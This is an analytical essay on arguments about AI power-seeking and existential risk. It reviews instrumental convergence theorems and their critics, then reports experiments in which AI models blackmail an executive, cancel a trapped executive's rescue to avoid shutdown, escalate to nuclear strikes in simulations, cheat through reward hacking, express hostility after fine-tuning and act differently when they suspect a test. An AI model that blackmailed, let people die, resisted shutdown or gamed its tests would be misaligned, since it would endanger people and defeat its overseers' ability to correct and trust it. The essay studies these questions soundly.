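In 2019, LeCun and Zador worried that fear of a robot takeover would distract people from AI's benefits and from more likely dangers, such as AI weapons, failures in systems that people's lives depend on, and job losses. They cited a prediction that 47% of American jobs might eventually disappear. LeCun now also says that the heads of AI companies frighten the public and harm their own industry when they talk about extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor think more ordinary work is being neglected. Their May 2026 essay on whether AI risks require extraordinary government intervention is subtitled "Let's not skip the hard work of AI governance".

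*Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk* (2026) calls the first complaint the Distraction Argument. It has some merit, since governments and researchers have limited time. But some precautions serve both purposes. The better barriers that LeCun wants around careless agents would also hold back an agent with bad aims, at least while it was too weak to get past them.

Kulveit and colleagues worry that research on AI takeover has a different blind spot. It tries to make sure that individual systems are honest and have no dangerous abilities, but every system could meet those standards in a gradual disempowerment. The researchers would also measure how much of the economy AI accounts for, how many major company decisions it makes and whether laws are becoming too complicated for people to understand. They suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions and taxing AI revenue,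 but expect these limits to be mostly stopgaps, because companies would have more reason to get around them as AI became more profitable.

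## Whether almost any goal leads to seeking power over people

Most people fill in their tax returns because trouble with the tax office would interfere with almost everything else they want, not because they like forms. Bostrom (2012) uses this example in *The Superintelligent Will* to show that a goal can be very common without being an urge. LeCun may well be right that machines have no instinct to dominate, but an AI might still seek power as a means to its other goals.

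The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that advanced AI systems would probably have certain "basic drives", or "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom calls his own version the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that some things would improve an agent's chances of achieving its final goal across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them.

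He discusses five: survival, keeping the same final goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. An AI whose only goal was to calculate digits of pi would have a use for all of them. It would stop calculating digits if someone switched it off or gave it a different goal. More intelligence could help it find a faster method, better technology could give it faster computers, and more resources would let it build more of them. Even an AI with a modest goal might keep gathering resources. If its goal was to have exactly 32 paperclips, it could use more resources to keep checking that it really had 32, as long as it had no better use for them.

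Bostrom allows for many exceptions. An agent might change its own goals so that others would trust it to keep an agreement. It might not try to become smarter if it could easily get good advice. An agent with equally strong rivals might find no resources left to take. But he writes that the behaviour of the AI calculating pi "would instantly take a sinister turn" if it ever expected to get more digits by destroying humanity than by cooperating.

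### A theorem about keeping options open

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to express this idea mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They model an agent's world as a set of states. In each state the agent picks an action, which takes it to another state or leaves it where it is. A reward function gives every state a number, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as it can over time.

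The discount rate, written γ (gamma), is the share of its value that a reward keeps when it comes one step later (0.99 in Saklakov's model). Turner and colleagues use it to define the power that an agent has in a state:

Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) · E[V\*(s) − R(s)]

- *s* is the state the agent is in.
- *R(s)* is the reward for being there now. The formula subtracts it because the agent can no longer do anything about where it already is.
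- *V\*(s)* is the total discounted reward that the agent collects from that state onwards if it always acts in the best possible way.
- *E* means the average over many possible reward functions, because power is the ability to achieve a wide range of goals.
- *(1 − γ) / γ* turns a long sum of rewards into an average per step, so that power doesn't grow without limit as the agent becomes more patient.

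Suppose the reservoir system must either let its engineers switch it off for good or carry on. If it carries on, at the next step it picks one of three water levels (full, half full or empty) and holds the reservoir there forever. Including being off, there are four possible end states. We know nothing about the system's goals, so we give every state a random reward between 0 and 1.

Once the system is off it stays off, and the reward for being off averages 1/2, so its power when off is 1/2. If it carries on, it can choose the highest of three random rewards, *m*. Collecting *m* at every later step is worth γm ÷ (1 − γ) in total, and multiplying by (1 − γ) / γ leaves *m*. The highest of three random numbers between 0 and 1 averages 3/4, so the system's power if it carries on is 3/4.

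A patient system gives little weight to the single step it spends choosing a level, so its choice depends almost entirely on which of the four end states is best. Each is equally likely to be the best, so shutdown is the right choice in one case in four and carrying on is right in the other three. A system with γ at 0 would look only one step ahead and would be as likely to prefer shutdown as carrying on.

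The theorem doesn't need random rewards. Any four different numbers, say 9, 5, 2 and 1, can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways, and shutdown gets the 9 in only 6 of them. Whenever it does, swapping its reward with the full reservoir's produces a case in which carrying on is best. So shutdown can't be best in more than half of the arrangements, whatever the numbers are, and this is all that the original theorem guarantees. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) raises the guaranteed share that favours staying on to three-quarters in a similar small environment. The paper also suggests that in the video game Pac-Man, where a player who avoids the ghosts can reach thousands of different endings, dying at once would be best under perhaps one reward function in a million.

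That result is impressive for an argument that assumes so little, but it shows less than it may seem to. Shutdown does badly because the theorem compares it with all the other endings combined; an empty reservoir is also the best ending in only one case in four. The model also contains no people whose plans the system could frustrate. Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient agents would gather resources at the expense of others, but say they don't yet formally understand when seeking power would disempower anyone else. They also assume an agent that acts perfectly, and they count every way of assigning the rewards equally, although developers try to choose good ones.

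### Wanting power at any price

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three easily confused claims: that power would help with many goals, that many agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would be permanently disempowered. An existential catastrophe requires the third claim, and he thinks the usual arguments support only the weaker two.

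Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the law. Most people want wages, few would commit a serious crime for money, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that a state that seeks power doesn't necessarily wipe out its competitors, since it may care at least modestly about the people who live in them.

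Thorstad has three objections to using Turner and colleagues' theorem as a warning about catastrophe. The first is that the theorem is about avoiding shutdown. It would help explain why we couldn't simply switch off an AI that already wanted to disempower humanity, but it doesn't show that an AI would want to disempower us. An AI that wanted to save the whales would also want to be in a better position to save them.

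He then replaces the single "off" state with a large network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland. An AI that enters can move freely between these states but can never leave, and it does nothing there except something like counting sheep. If the reservoir system could choose between three water levels and a Dreamland with 97 states, random rewards would make a Dreamland state the best of the 100 end states 97% of the time. If AIs really would go there, developers could remove the danger by offering them the option. If they wouldn't, because 97 ways of counting sheep are much the same to them, then counting end states is not a good way to predict how they would respond to shutdown.

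One possible reply is that a useful AI has goals in the outside world, such as building houses or selling electricity, which none of Dreamland's states would satisfy. I think this is right, but it relies on knowing something about the AI's goals, and the theorem's main attraction was that we didn't need to.

The remaining objection is that randomly shuffled rewards have little to do with how real agents get their values. Thorstad could help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and he values these at 1, −100, −150 and −500. If we assigned the same four numbers at random, helping her would rank first in only 6 of 24 cases, just as shutdown did. But his upbringing and his capacity to learn about morality made the other assignments unlikely, and listing more crimes he could commit wouldn't make him any more dangerous. He expects a superintelligence to have learned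 enough about morality to prefer its own shutdown to disempowering humanity.

This is his most damaging objection because it applies to any argument that counts possible goals, including the argument that most possible states of the world contain no living people. The objection leaves open the factual question of how closely an AI's training resembles a decent upbringing.

### What random desires would lead to

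In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that a superintelligence's desires are random, but still finds most of Bostrom's list doubtful. He distinguishes what would be useful to have from what it would be rational to pursue. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his goals, but he is unlikely to try to become one because it would take time and he might fail. An AI that wanted only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would be foolish to hoard resources first, since that would delay the milk.

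Gallow shows that in a one-off choice between any two acts, random desires are exactly as likely to favour one as the other. With more acts, or a series of choices, he finds three biases.

The first is towards acts with predictable results. If an act could lead to many different outcomes, its expected value is an average of the good and bad ones, so it is less often the best option.

Another bias is towards keeping one's present desires. Suppose an AI will later choose between *a* and *b*. If it keeps its desires, it can choose whichever it prefers, but if it accepts new ones, it will choose *a*. Changing is worthwhile only if the AI values having new desires and *a* more than keeping its present desires and getting either *a* or *b*. If the values of these three outcomes come from the same random distribution, that happens one time in three. Some philosophers reject even this item on Bostrom's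 list. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

Finally, there is a bias towards choices that lead to more choices. The arithmetic is the same as for shutdown. If an AI can take one prize today or wait and choose one of three others, today's prize is the best in only one case in four.

But preferring to have more choices is different from preferring to survive. Suppose an AI can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. Each time it survives, it gets the same choice again. If the AI settles on a whole plan in advance, only one plan starts with the safe option and many start with roulette, so random desires will usually favour starting with roulette. It is also not obvious that exterminating people would lead to more choices, because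 other people constantly force decisions on us.

Gallow also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are very unlikely to say either. But he calculates that in a choice between three acts, random desires have at least a 25% chance of favouring each one. That would be terrifying if an AI's only options were to help people, leave them alone or attack them. Real agents have far more options, though, and this guaranteed minimum halves with each option added.

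Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that Gallow mostly studies one-off choices, whereas an AI would seek power through a long series of steps. They add that his findings about such series don't contradict instrumental convergence. Gallow also assumes that how much an AI likes one outcome is unrelated to how much it likes another, which seems unrealistic. An AI that is pleased by a million paperclips will presumably be pleased by a million and one. Resources help most when an AI wants something it can always have more of, so assuming purely random desires may understate how attractive resources are.

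*The Veto Variable* (2026) tries to avoid the argument about which goals are probable by treating people's ability to override an AI as a disadvantage to the AI whatever its goal is. It concedes that the size of this disadvantage is an open question. An AI with a slight reason to escape human control may have much stronger reasons not to, so we can't predict what it will do from the direction of the incentive alone.

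### How training could produce a catastrophic goal

If we can't learn much about the danger by counting possible goals, the case for it must rest on the goals that training would actually produce. Two known kinds of failure are relevant, and Thorstad gives small examples of both.

Reward misspecification means rewarding something other than what developers want. One agent was rewarded for seeing fewer dry tomatoes, so it put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. Another was supposed to stack a red brick on a blue one, but its reward depended on how high the top of the red brick was when the agent let go. It learned to stand the red brick on end and let it fall.

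Goal misgeneralisation, the failure in which the reservoir system pursued the gauge reading, can happen even when the reward is right. An agent that learned to open chests with keys kept collecting keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. Another agent, trained to harvest trees where they were plentiful, learned to chop as fast as possible and caused deforestation when it moved somewhere new.

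Stuart Russell gives a larger-scale example of the same problem, in which people ask a superintelligence to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within weeks, it gives every living person several tumours so that it can test millions of compounds at once. It causes the tumours deliberately, but only as a means of finding a cure.

Thorstad agrees that AIs will be misaligned to some degree. An AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but not dangerous. He thinks an AI would cause a catastrophe only if it cared far too little about humanity being disempowered, or cared so much about something else that an achievable amount of it outweighed the harm.

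An invented example shows how the second fault could stay hidden. Suppose an AI values humanity's freedom at a million points and gets one point for every billion digits of pi it calculates. If seizing every computer on Earth would gain it only 100,000 points, it leaves people free. If it later learns to turn planets into computers and expects to gain ten billion points, it takes away people's freedom, even though it values that freedom as much as before. An AI that valued our freedom at only ten points would have been dangerous from the start, and developers might have noticed the fault sooner.

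Thorstad doubts that training will produce anything like this. Crude instructions are dangerous when a machine follows them literally, but language models understand a good deal about what people mean. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was already far from the best, to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly. He asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours, and it said no, for the right moral reasons. He also expects goals to misgeneralise less as systems train on a wider range of situations, and notes that many known failures involve very simple agents.

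The examples of the bucket and the keys are a long way from catastrophe. GPT-4o's answer is weaker evidence. It shows that the model can recognise a monstrous plan, which is an improvement on the tomato agent, but an AI can know what people would want and still pursue something else. A better test is how AI systems act when harm would serve their goals. Even good conduct might not settle the matter, because an AI with bad goals would have an incentive to hide them. Thorstad credits this point to the philosophers Richard Ngo and Adam Bales, among others.

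### What success at long tasks rewards

AI systems don't acquire goals at random in training, and both defenders and critics of instrumental convergence can use this fact in their arguments. Developers increasingly want agents that finish long tasks. In training, an agent that keeps some money in reserve, obtains the access it needs and avoids interruptions will tend to finish more of them, and training reinforces whatever led to success.

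The agent with the keys needed them in training only to open chests, but it came to collect them for their own sake. An AI that learned to gather money and access as a means might likewise keep gathering them when its task no longer required it. This makes an AI more likely to want some kind of power than it would be if its goals were chosen at random. It doesn't make an AI equally likely to want power over humanity, because few training tasks offer such power, and developers can penalise an agent that exceeds its permissions.

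There is little direct evidence, and it is mixed. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) followed one small language model through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The share of its test answers that showed reasoning toward aims such as evading shutdown rose from 25% to 46%, then fell to 12%. The study tested only one model on 76 questions and measured stated plans rather than actions, but a simple version of the argument would have led us to expect steady growth.

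Joseph Carlsmith, who also multiplied probabilities for each step of his argument, doesn't rely on random goals either. As Thorstad sets it out, Carlsmith argues that powerful agents will become possible, that people will have strong incentives to build them, and that aligned ones will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that look good enough to use. Some of the misaligned ones will seek power over people, because power is useful for accomplishing objectives "almost by definition". So an AI already behaving in unintended ways to pursue a bad objective has a reason to gain power and keep it. This argument avoids the objection about shuffled rewards, but it doesn't establish how bad the objective will be, and it applies equally to the AI that is too fond of green tea.

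Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung give further reasons to expect AIs to seek more than a moderate amount of power. Companies will want AIs with open-ended goals, such as making as much money as possible, and a lot of power is more useful for such goals than a little. Disempowering humanity might also be easy for an AI that was far superior to us. Even if an AI had a more direct way to achieve its goal, it could use that and seek power too, just as people drink water to survive and also look after their health in other ways.

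Some critics doubt that AIs will have one overriding goal. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) points out that language models learn from texts with widely varied values and respond differently in different contexts. It regards this variety as useful to an intelligent system rather than as a flaw that a superintelligence would remove. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that an AI governed by many competing habits could still plan, and could still develop a habit of seeking power if doing so had worked in training. Both points seem right to me. A mixture of values makes an AI more likely to have some that oppose harming people, but those values may not be strong enough to prevent it from doing so.

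Alexander Turner, the theorem's lead author, used his 2022 thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, to extend the theory from perfect agents to ones that learn. He still finds the theorems interesting, but he has since come to think that reasoning about optimal agents is a misguided way to predict real ones. Similarly, nobody predicts people's behaviour by imagining the best possible human by evolution's standard, who would presumably be born knowing a vast amount.

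Turner (2024), in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, sees too little evidence that future language models would become an existential risk without someone directing them at large-scale tasks. He remains concerned about people who deliberately build agents, hand economic decisions to machines or use AI to concentrate power. The exception for agents is a large one, because companies now sell them for long tasks.

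### When power would be worth the harm

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the original idea against Gallow and an earlier version of Thorstad's critique. Tarsney measures power by the range of probabilities an agent can give to different outcomes. If one position allows everything another does and a little more in every direction, any agent that maximises its expected success and prefers some outcomes to others will choose the first, and will accept at least a small risk to get it.

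Real choices are rarely so simple, because most of them create some options and remove others. Suppose there are four equally likely outcomes and an AI can have one of two powers. It can rule out one outcome and leave the other three equally likely, or it can raise the chance of one outcome to a half and reduce each of the others to a sixth. The table shows the AI's chance of getting an outcome it likes with each power.

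| | Rule out one outcome | Make one outcome more likely |
|---|---|---|
| It dislikes only one outcome | 100% | 83% |
| It likes only one outcome | 33% | 50% |

Neither position is more powerful in a sense that would let us predict what an AI with unknown goals would choose. Tarsney proves that this problem affects every general ranking of power. But it matters much less when an AI has a good chance of near-absolute power, since almost any agent would want to be able to bring about almost any outcome. Tarsney thinks we may be able to predict fairly little from instrumental convergence in a world where even the strongest agents have rivals and seizing power is risky.

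Gaining power also doesn't always take it from somebody else. In Tarsney's example, friends ordering a pizza are all so obliging that any one of them could have whatever toppings they suggested. Each has complete power over the pizza, and nobody has lost any. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't give way, as with an AI whose engineers want to switch it off.

Even if an AI has a reason to avoid shutdown, it may not be willing to harm people to do so. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that an existential catastrophe would itself ruin many final goals. To conclude that an AI would cause one to avoid shutdown, we have to assume that it places no final value on things like human welfare, or that its other goals can outweigh them. Both are possible, but neither follows from the fact that survival is useful. If an AI did harm people to avoid shutdown,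 it would intend the harm as a means and not an end, because it wouldn't have harmed them if they had already been powerless to stop it.

The argument does show that an AI would have some reason to seek power over people. That reason gets stronger as the AI's chance of success rises, but other things can outweigh it. Suppose total power is worth 100 points to an AI, and a failed attempt would lose it 20. With a 1% chance of success, an attempt is worth 1 − 19.8 = −18.8 points, so the AI behaves well even if it cares nothing for us. With the same goal and a 90% chance, an attempt is worth 90 − 2 = 88 points, so the AI will leave people in charge only if it values that at more than 88 points.

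## What AI systems do in tests when harm to people serves their goal

Experiments can partly show how much weight an AI gives to people's lives compared with its goal. Researchers write fictional situations in which a person's death would help the model do its job or avoid replacement, and record what it does over many runs. These experiments measure how likely a model is to choose harm, not how capable it is of causing it.

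### The executive in the server room

In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a study in which it gave models from several developers the job of handling email at an invented company. The instructions set each model a goal, such as serving American interests, and the emails revealed that an executive was about to shut the model down. In the best-known version, the emails also showed that the executive was having an affair, and many models threatened to expose it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of runs, according to *Teaching Claude Why*, the company's 2026 summary of its later work on the problem.

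In another version, the model could let the executive die. *I must delete the evidence* (2026), a study of AI agents that cover up crimes, reports that models often chose the lethal action and that the Anthropic researchers called the scenario "egregious" and "highly improbable".

*From 8B to Frontier*, a 2026 forum post, describes a rerun with newer models. In the scenario, the executive who ordered the shutdown is trapped in a server room at 67°C with too little oxygen. An automatic system is about to send the emergency services, and the model has a code that would cancel the call. The rerun tested ten models, with 100 runs for each set of instructions. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged whether each response cancelled the rescue.

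| Model | Developer | Share of runs in which it cancelled the rescue |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | DeepSeek | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 86% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Google | 85% |
| Ministral 8B | Mistral | 16% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Alibaba | 11% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | Anthropic and OpenAI | 0–1% |

DeepSeek V3.2 weighed the executive's life against its own continued operation in its written reasoning and concluded that the executive's death would serve its goal. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not change the code and sent urgent emails saying where the executive was. GPT-5.5 considered exploiting the emergency in 68% of its responses but never did, so its low score was not due to overlooking the option.

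Nobody told the models to kill, so a death in this scenario isn't misuse, and DeepSeek's reasoning rules out an accident. The death is an intended means to the model's goal. If the executive were certain to die anyway, cancelling the rescue would gain the model nothing, so by Ward and colleagues' test the death was its reason for acting. We could object that the model only needed the executive out of the way, and that a long delay would have served its goal equally well. This objection raises the problem of closeness again, but the executive would die whether or not it is right.

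Results from the blackmail version suggest that models respond to what they stand to gain. DeepSeek Chat blackmailed the executive in 72% of runs when it faced both replacement and a conflict between its goal and the company's plans. When it faced only replacement, the figure fell to 24%, and among the small models to 1% or less. A model for which killing executives was a goal in itself would also cancel the rescue of one who had no plans to replace it, but the rerun didn't include that case. Other experiments have found that some models resist shutdown even when nobody's life is at stake.

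A one-sentence instruction not to jeopardise human safety reduced how often DeepSeek V4 Pro cancelled the rescue from 91% of runs to between 10% and 13%. But we wouldn't normally trust a person who refrained from killing only when reminded, and a company could forget to include the instruction, which doesn't always work anyway.

A model's behavior on lesser harms was a poor guide to what it did in the server room. Gemma 3 12B blackmailed the executive in 28% of runs but cancelled the rescue in 85%, while Kimi K2.6 blackmailed in 71% and cancelled the rescue in 4%. The scenarios also differ in what the model has to do, since blackmail requires composing a convincing threat and cancelling the rescue only requires entering a code, so these figures don't measure how much each model values a life.

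### Models in command of nuclear weapons

The server room scenario has only one potential victim, but other simulations put far more lives at stake by letting models make decisions about nuclear weapons. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) reported that models playing national leaders tended to escalate even when the game began without a conflict, and occasionally chose nuclear action.

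Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) ran 14,400 simulations in *Nuclear Deployed*, using 12 models that are now fairly old. In 4,800 of them, they tested whether an agent would take a catastrophic step, such as a nuclear strike, to complete its mission. Most models did so in 13% to 99% of runs, and better reasoning often made a model more likely to do it. The rates fell when the agent was allowed to abandon the mission or required to have permission, so some of the catastrophes came from giving it a mission with no acceptable way to fail. But some agents took the catastrophic step even against orders.

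In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each model played one of these games against a copy of itself. On every turn, both sides simultaneously chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each side also announced what it intended to do, and could lie.

In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for the battlefield. The table shows how often each model crossed three thresholds.

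| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached the level of threatening a strategic nuclear strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of its games | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 never chose all-out war, although the last column makes it look the most dangerous. Payne's simulator sometimes replaced a move with a more extreme one, to imitate the errors and misunderstandings of a real crisis. The simulator turned two of GPT-5.2's moves into all-out war. One was a final nuclear warning, and the other was a campaign of nuclear strikes that GPT-5.2 had described as "strictly limited to military targets".

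The deaths of soldiers in that campaign would have been an intended means, or at least a side effect that GPT-5.2 foresaw. GPT-5.2 did not aim for the all-out war that followed. But the simulator caused at least one such accident in 86% of matches, so ordering nuclear strikes in this game comes close to recklessness.

Gemini 3 Flash was the only model to choose all-out war. It did so within four turns, in a scenario about the fear of a first strike, which is close to the motive that Salib and Goldstein describe. In another game, it threatened to attack its opponent's cities and declared that "we either win together or perish together". This threat uses the prospect of mass death to make the other side give way. Carrying it out after it had failed would be harder to explain as a means to an end, because the deaths would no longer achieve anything.

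Threats seldom worked. After a nuclear move, the other side reduced its own level of force only 25% of the time. No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession, even when it was losing badly. The mildest action any of them took was to return to the starting position.

The game's rules explain part of this. The side that took the more extreme action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Deaths did not count toward any victory condition. A player trying to win therefore had good reason to escalate and could expect to lose by holding back. GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons in its four games against other models without a deadline, and it lost all four. When the scenario set a deadline, it used them in every game and won 75% of the time.

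Payne suggests that training made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate, but that the prospect of certain defeat could overcome this reluctance. That is plausible, although the scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways. Such a model would resemble the invented AI that respects people's freedom until it expects to gain ten billion points by taking it away. Testing it only when little is at stake would give a misleading impression of how it behaves.

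A much larger study found far more restraint. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) collected about 380,000 answers from eight models, including GPT-5.2. Experts in international relations wrote 76 scenarios about escalation, and the models recommended one of five responses to each. Every model chose to use nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of its answers, but chose to threaten nuclear force in 8% to 22%, depending on the model.

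These figures are easier to reconcile with Payne's than they look, because Payne counts games and Jensen and colleagues count single decisions. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two sides made about 31 decisions between them. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, the chance of at least one strike in a game would be:

1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 47%

Repetition can therefore turn a rare choice into a common event, but it isn't enough to reach 95%. The rest of the gap probably comes from the games, in which models faced threats from opponents and rules that rewarded escalation.

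Jensen and colleagues also asked every question five times, and all five answers matched on only 43% of the escalation prompts. DeepSeek-V3.2 was the least consistent, choosing a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others on 42% of these prompts. It chose nuclear threats and strikes about 8 percentage points more often when the prompt also described a threat to the state's survival and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike. An agent that wanted a nuclear war would choose nuclear options more consistently and with less encouragement.

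### Hostility that nobody asked for

The models in these simulations hurt people to win or survive. In a different kind of experiment, models have expressed hostility to humanity when they had nothing to gain from it.

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues further trained GPT-4o on example answers that contained code with security holes but didn't mention the holes. When they then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming, it sometimes replied that AIs should enslave humans, or gave dangerous advice. The researchers named this effect emergent misalignment, and the journal Nature published the work in 2026.

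When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a lesson on computer security, the model learned to write the same code without becoming hostile, so the code alone doesn't explain the result. Language models can imitate many kinds of character, and secretly giving someone dangerous code is what a malicious character would do. Training on such examples probably makes the model more likely to act like that character in other situations.

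Anthropic found something similar in a November 2025 study of reward hacking, which means getting the reward for a task without doing the task properly. A model that learned to cheat on programming exercises also behaved worse in unrelated tests. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in those exercises, it kept cheating, but the bad behaviour mostly didn't spread. This makes reward misspecification look more worrying than it did with the agent that had a bucket on its head, which only stopped watering the tomatoes. A more sophisticated model may also learn something about what kind of agent it is.

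The statements about enslaving people come closest of these results to showing harm as an end in itself, because the model had no other goal that hostility would serve. But a model that says AIs should rule hasn't made a plan to bring this about, and Betley's model gave ordinary answers much of the time. The researchers could also train a model to be hostile only when a prompt contained a particular trigger, which looks more like switching between characters than holding a lasting aim.

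No experiment described here has found a model with a stable aim of ending humanity. We would expect such a model to pursue that aim across different tasks and instructions, and to give up other things for it. The models in these tests changed their behaviour when someone added a sentence about safety, set a deadline or asked again.

Instability is only partly reassuring, though. A person could start a nuclear war on a single bad day, and an AI that made a catastrophic choice in one run out of fifty would be very dangerous if it faced the choice every week. An AI with a stable aim would also be persistent, and would keep looking for opportunities after its first attempt failed.

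### Are the tests too contrived?

Critics reasonably argue that these scenarios are unrealistic. An AI assistant rarely learns on the same day that an executive is about to shut it down and that the executive will die unless help arrives. The scenarios' writers have usually removed the easy ways out, so the model must either do something terrible or fail at its task.

The researchers also look for situations that produce bad behaviour, so the percentages can't be used to estimate how often a model would misbehave in ordinary use. One of the researchers on the 2025 study, quoted in *Tales of Agentic Misalignment* by the blogger thezvi, said they had optimised their prompts for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The same prompts then worked unchanged on models from four other developers, which makes the behaviour harder to dismiss as a quirk of one model.

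Anthropic's researchers say they were trying only to establish that there are situations in which a model will do something terrible without anyone telling it to misbehave or to pursue its goal at all costs. One convincing example is enough to establish that, but we can't tell from it how often models will behave this way.

The complaint that tests give the model no way out also applies to some tests more than others. It's a fair criticism of *Nuclear Deployed*, in which agents behaved better once they could abandon the mission. In the server room test, the model could save the executive by doing nothing, because the automatic system was about to send the emergency services. It would then be replaced, but we want an AI to accept replacement rather than kill someone.

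To check whether their five options had forced models into choices they wouldn't otherwise make, Jensen and colleagues repeated a sample of the questions with "None of the above" as an extra answer. In the escalation scenarios, models chose it 12 times out of 64, usually to combine the existing options or attach conditions to them. Across all subjects, the models proposed 40 alternatives, and only one contained a nuclear element. The original options did leave out some answers that were more careful, but most of the alternatives were close to an existing option.

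Defenders of these tests were often asked why nobody had seen such behaviour outside them. In 2025, the researcher quoted by thezvi answered that AI agents had limited permissions and often needed human approval. Agents have since gained more freedom, and in 2026 some broke into real computer systems. Those incidents raise questions of their own, but they weaken the claim that harmful behaviour occurs only in fictional scenarios.

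### Playing the villain

A more interesting objection is that the models are acting out fiction. Their training data includes many stories in which a computer learns that its owners plan to switch it off, and in most of them the computer resists. Summerfield and colleagues' warning about role-play applies with some force here, because the test scenario resembles the opening of a thriller.

Anthropic's own later research supports this objection. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) concludes that Claude treated the 2025 scenarios as the beginning of a dramatic story and did what it expected an AI in such a story to do. At the time, most of its safety training consisted of ordinary conversations, which hadn't taught it how to behave as an agent with tools. When Kutasov and colleagues gave the AI in one scenario a name other than Claude, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved considerably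 worse, though it still misbehaved fairly often under its own name. Apparently the effect of the safety training depended partly on the model playing the character called Claude.

Training a model on new fictional stories about AIs that behave well, together with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, reduced its rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. Most of the stories had nothing to do with blackmail. If new stories can change the behaviour this much, earlier stories were probably a large part of the cause.

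If the models were role-playing, it is less likely that they had a hidden wish to survive at any cost. That doesn't make them safe, because a real crisis may also look like a thriller. If a company actually plans to replace an AI agent, and the agent reads about it in the company's email, it will see the same cues that set off the bad behaviour in the test. The role-play theory implies that the agent would then behave badly too, when good behaviour matters most.

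### Models that know they are in a test

The researchers in the 2025 study also asked Claude whether it thought the blackmail scenario was real. Claude blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it decided that the scenario was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it decided that it was a test. These figures count against the view that models misbehave only because they know that nobody can get hurt, though they cover only the blackmail scenario and not the server room one.

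The comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment that controlled what the model believed. Claude's answer might have resulted from its decision rather than caused it. Suspicion of the set-up might also have led Claude both to behave well and to call the situation a test. And a model absorbed in playing a character would say the situation was real because the character would think so.

A newer study, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), found little connection between suspecting a test and misbehaving. In its new scenarios, several leading models helped with fraud or acted against their users' instructions, though without killing anyone. In one scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro said in 12 of 20 runs that it might be in a test. It secretly interfered with its users' work in 7 of those 12 runs (58%) and in 4 of the other 8 (50%), a difference that could easily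 be due to chance with so few runs.

Good results have become harder to interpret as models have become better at noticing tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so testers could miss dangerous abilities before release. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the blackmail scenario as a test in its reasoning, and a commenter on *From 8B to Frontier* suggested that this might account for its perfect score. The model also gave reasons why its own survival wouldn't justify blackmail, but it could have written them whether it had learned the right principle or had only learned to recognise the test.

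### What made newer models behave better

Anthropic's and OpenAI's models have improved greatly since 2025. Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. In the rerun by *From 8B to Frontier*, the blackmail rate for OpenAI's models fell from 91% for GPT-4.1 to 1% for GPT-5.4 and zero for GPT-5.5. Over the same period, the rate for DeepSeek's models rose from 72% to 99% across four models, although the newer ones responded better to safety instructions. More capable models can therefore behave better, but greater capability alone doesn't ensure that they will.

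Kutasov and colleagues tried several ways of training the behaviour out. They first trained the model on thousands of situations like those in the tests, each paired with a response in which the model didn't take the harmful option. This reduced the average rate of misconduct across three tests only from 22% to 15%. When the responses also discussed the model's values and why it was declining, the rate fell to about 3%.

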